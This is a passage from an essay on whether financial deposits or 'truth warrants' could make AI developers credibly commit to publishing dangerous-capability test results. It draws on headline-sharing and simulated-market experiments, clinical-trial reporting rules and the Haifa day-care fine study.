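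In the last experiment, readers had used warrants themselves before they rated any headlines. Warrants again raised their ratings of true headlines, but not of false ones. Experience may have taught them to use the signal better, though the experiment also included new headlines. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans shared more accurately when they could use warrants, but other people's warrants had no detectable effect on these partisans' beliefs. A deposit may likewise fail to change the beliefs of people who have already made up their minds about AI companies.

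The participants were passing on other people's news, and most felt little ownership of it. A developer that vouches for its own test is more like a seller who vouches for a product. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a draft paper, studied 250 people who shopped in a simulated market. In each of seven rounds, seven sellers advertised products as high quality, and each buyer could choose up to three. Half of the buyers saw only sellers' ratings. The other half also saw which products carried a warrant, and could pay a fee to challenge a warranted claim and collect the seller's deposit if the claim was false.

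Warranted products sold better and made their first sale about three rounds earlier than unwarranted ones in the same market. Much of this advantage came from sales that other sellers lost. The paper's regression implies that a seller with neutral ratings sold an average of about 0.37 units per round in the market without warrants. In the market with warrants, the average was 0.49 for a warranted product and 0.19 for an unwarranted one. Total sales fell by 11.4%, probably because warranted products cost 20% more and buyers had no extra money to spend.

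The sellers were computer programs with fixed strategies, so the experiment can't show that deposits make sellers more honest. The draft does report fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but a note beside that statement marks it as still needing statistical testing. The buyers' behaviour is more informative because they were real people. Some challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, even though the computer never made a mistake and they were certain to lose their fee. People evidently check when a reward is on offer, but an examiner should expect unfounded challenges as well as good ones.

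### Who volunteers

The market's payoffs show why claimants with something to hide stay out of such schemes. An honest seller earned 6 from the sale of a warranted product. A seller who warranted a bad product and lost the challenge earned 2. A seller who passed off a bad product without a warrant earned 8, more than anyone else, provided somebody bought it. The deposit discouraged false warranted claims, but cheats could still sell without a warrant, and the deposit could hurt them only if buyers avoided those products.

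Whether an audience should hold the lack of a deposit against a developer depends on how many honest developers post one. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is below the danger level. Developers with bad results never post a deposit, and a share *a* of those with good results do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer without a deposit has a safe system is

0.7(1 − *a*) / (0.7(1 − *a*) + 0.3).

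If 70% of developers have good results and only they post deposits, the chance that a developer without a deposit has good results depends on how many of them take part. When 5% of them post deposits, the chance is 69%, so abstaining does a developer almost no harm. It falls to 54% when half of them post deposits and to 19% when nine in ten do. The few developers that post deposits early on may gain credibility for themselves, but they put hardly any pressure on the others. Honest developers that cannot afford a deposit suffer most when deposits become common.

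One reply is that reputation can lead people to expect that everyone will take part. The simulated market gives this some support, since unwarranted products sold badly once buyers could see that sellers had a choice, though buyers with a fixed budget may also have had little left to spend on them. The British universities are evidence against it. They have reputations to protect, and the World Health Organization had published standards calling for prompt reporting, but they did not post results on the American website for most of their trials that were due to report. Reputation puts pressure on a claimant only if the claimant's audience notices what is missing. It also matters less to a party that can start again under a new name. Sellers in the simulated market could do so for free, and a small testing firm could do it cheaply, but a large AI developer could not.

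Law can create the expectation more directly by naming who has to report, and customers can create it by refusing to buy without a report. The approved drugs suggest that such a condition works well when the claimant needs the other party's consent. But claimants can avoid a legal duty by staying outside its scope. The clinical-trial rule excludes the earliest human drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. By July 2024, ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies, and the rule did not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Under a similar law for AI tests, developers would be tempted to avoid reporting unwelcome results by calling the run a pilot.

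### Fines that people treat as prices

A deposit can also weaken a claimant's sense that it has a duty to report. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled in those centres and did not increase in the other four. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents continued to arrive late as often as they had while it was in force.

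Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and afterwards they may have felt they were paying for extra care. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt, which is that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them for being late.

Either explanation could apply to a developer. Suppose a developer has deposited $50,000 but would save $2 million by keeping its report sealed. Its managers might have opened the report without a deposit because they had promised to, but now they might decide that $50,000 is a fair price for silence and tell critics that the company has paid the agreed penalty. A small deposit could therefore be worse than none, and the Haifa results suggest that removing it later might not restore the sense of obligation.

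The objection is weaker against large deposits. The parents faced a fine of $3, and a fine of $300 would probably have made most of them arrive on time, whatever they felt about the teacher. The study also covered only ten centres in one city, and the parents had no bad news to conceal. The clinical-trial fines failed for a different reason, since companies did not have to pay anything until the FDA sent a notice.

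The terms of a deposit can make a developer less likely to treat it as the price of withholding the report. They can state that forfeiting the money does not release the developer from its promise, and they can require a further payment for every month the report stays sealed, much as the FDA's daily fines continue until a company posts its results. A developer that wanted to keep the report sealed permanently would then have to keep paying, and its name would stay on the public list of overdue reports.
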